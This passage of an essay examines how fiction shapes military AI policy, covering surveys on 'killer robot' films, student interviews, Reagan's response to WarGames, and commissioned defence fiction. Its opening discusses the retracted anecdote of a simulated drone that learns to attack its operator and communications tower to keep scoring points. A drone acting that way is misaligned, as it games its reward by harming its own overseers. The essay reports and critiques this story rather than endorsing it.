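The story is also less likely to come true outside a simulation for two reasons. The drone could learn to attack its operator and the tower only if its designers had made it possible to shoot them in the simulation. And a fielded drone whose software no longer learns during missions couldn't discover a new tactic by trial and error, though it might carry one over from training. The War Zone also asked why designers would only take points away for attacking friendly forces when they could block such attacks with geofencing, a limit on where the drone may operate.

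Hamilton said that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to realise that the outcome was plausible. He may be right, but simulations are meant for testing plausible outcomes. A real trial could have shown how often software finds such a trick and which scoring rules prevent it, and it would have cost far less than a flight test.

He told the story in a talk that warned against relying too much on AI. Many people then believed a dramatic summary of the talk without checking whether the test had happened. The damage was limited because many later reports included the correction, but an invented failure can also do harm by leading officers to reject a drone for a fault it doesn't have.

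### Do killer-robot films change people's minds?

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger, has wondered whether people would fear autonomous weapons if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films. The Estonian research centre ICDS (2018) quotes him as saying that he is "continually struck" by their influence on the debate. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking officer in the US military, spoke of the "Terminator Conundrum". The films have clearly supplied some of the debate's vocabulary, though they may not have caused people's fear of the weapons.

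In a 2013 survey by Carpenter, people were about as likely to support the idea of a ban campaign whether she called it the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or described it as a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons.

Carpenter and Kevin Young ran a fuller experiment, which they published in 2018 and summarised for Good Authority, a political science website. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and asked which of a list of popular films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half the participants answered these questions before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so the films were fresh in their minds, and the other half answered them afterwards. They also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" in the survey affected the answers.

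Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Only the most devoted viewers of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons than other participants, and more so if the film questions came first. When participants explained their views in their own words, most gave moral or tactical reasons and few mentioned science fiction.

Young and Carpenter conclude that Americans oppose these weapons mainly because of legitimate worries about the weapons themselves. Their results are evidence against the claim that campaigners have frightened the public with a scary name, but weaker evidence that films have no effect.

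The sample size limits which effects the experiment could detect. If each version of a question went to 500 people and about half of them opposed the weapons, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about six percentage points. The experiment would then probably have missed a real effect of four points. The summary doesn't give the sizes of the effects, so it doesn't show how close to zero they were.

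The experiment also can't answer Scharre's question. It compared people who had just been reminded of the films in the survey with people who hadn't, but nearly everyone in both groups had grown up in a country where Skynet is widely known. If the films changed American attitudes in the 1980s, both groups would already show the change. The result for fans doesn't establish that films made them wary, because people who were already wary may choose to watch films about dangerous machines.

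In interviews for *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) asked 60 university students in Budapest to imagine a very bad future with AI and robots, then a very good one, and separately to say what they expected to happen. For the bad future, many students thought first of *The Terminator*. About a third used a film title as shorthand, and one said, "Like the Matrix!" For the good future, they offered brief, general hopes, such as better healthcare.

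Most of the students didn't treat the films as predictions, but they thought milder versions of the problems might be real. The sample was small and made up of young city-dwellers who studied non-technical subjects, so other groups may differ. The interviews were about AI in general, not weapons.

If the same gap exists for weapons, it could distort people's judgment. Almost anyone can picture a robot army hunting survivors, but it is harder to picture an interceptor saving a barracks, or a staff officer approving her 50th target of the morning without looking at it closely. People might then reject a useful weapon because it reminds them of Skynet, or accept a poorly tested one because it doesn't.

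### What Reagan asked after watching *WarGames*

The best case for a film's influence on policy concerns computer security. Kaplan (2016), in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, reconstructed the events from interviews and Reagan Library documents. President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. In the film, a teenager nearly starts a nuclear war by breaking into NORAD's computer over a phone line. The following Wednesday, Reagan interrupted a White House meeting about arms control to describe the plot, and asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General John Vessey, whether it could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think."

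Fifteen months of memos and studies followed, and on 17 September Reagan signed the resulting directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984).

Officials could answer the president within a week because they already knew about the problem. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned in 1967 that outsiders could break into networked computers. Donald Latham, who drafted both Vessey's reply and most of the directive, had worked for the National Security Agency (NSA) and knew that it was breaking into Soviet and Chinese systems. Ware also advised the screenwriters, telling them that officers who wanted to work from home sometimes left a way into NORAD's computer. Officials had paid little attention to his warning for years before it reached the president through the film.

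*In 1976, NSA Was Tasked to Help Secure Private Communications* (Aftergood, 2012) also describes an earlier directive on a related problem, from President Gerald Ford's administration, about Soviet interception of messages, including those of defence contractors. It concerned communications more than break-ins to computers, so Reagan's directive still added something new.

The film therefore probably had more effect on when the government acted and how much attention senior officials paid than on what they decided. A directive might have come a few years later without it. Drafts from before June 1983 would be good evidence that officials were already moving toward a directive, while a lack of such drafts would strengthen the case that the film mattered.

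The policy that followed *WarGames* also shows how little control filmmakers have over what people take from a film. It focused on hacking and gave much less attention to the film's opening question, whether a computer should replace officers who hesitate. Latham's draft put the NSA in charge of securing computers throughout the country, including private ones, and Congress passed a law to stop it. Members of Congress also watched clips from the film at hearings on the first federal laws against hacking, according to MEL Magazine.

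David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised the film's writers, believes it also led both superpowers to put more people in the loop. He gives no evidence, and he has an obvious reason to like the idea. Mark Weinberg, a Reagan press aide, denies that films changed the president's nuclear policy and says Reagan had formed his views well before. Weinberg was loyal to Reagan and may have wanted to protect him from the charge that he governed by film, but he did watch this one with him.

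### Stories that armed forces order

Some defence ministries now commission fiction. France announced in 2019 that it would recruit a "Red Team" of science fiction writers to imagine threats its planners might overlook, and the team wrote scenarios set between 2030 and 2060. In 2023 Britain's defence ministry published *Stories from Tomorrow*, a collection of short stories about how new technology might change its work. Reynolds (2023) notes research suggesting that popular culture shaped how policymakers understood the Cold War, so fiction probably influenced them before ministries began commissioning it.

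A story can show how separate faults combine better than a list of risks can. For example, a writer could follow one drone that is ordered in a rush, tested in an exercise without civilian vehicles, and then sent over a road full of refugees under the supervision of a tired reviewer. A procurement officer who read it might ask for tractors on the test range. Fiction can also show the harm caused by delay, perhaps through a base that loses 30 soldiers because its interceptors have not yet been approved.

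Detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. If a plot depends on four independent events that each have a 50% chance, the whole plot has about a 6% chance. Planners who remember a story vividly may prepare for that exact sequence and neglect duller ones. When a writer works for a ministry, officials may also prefer stories in which the new weapons perform well.

A ministry that hires novelists could check whether their stories are worth the money by giving one group of officers a story about a failing drone and another a plain list of the same faults, then asking both to design a test for a different weapon. If the first group thought of more ways the weapon could fail, the ministry would have good reason to keep hiring novelists.
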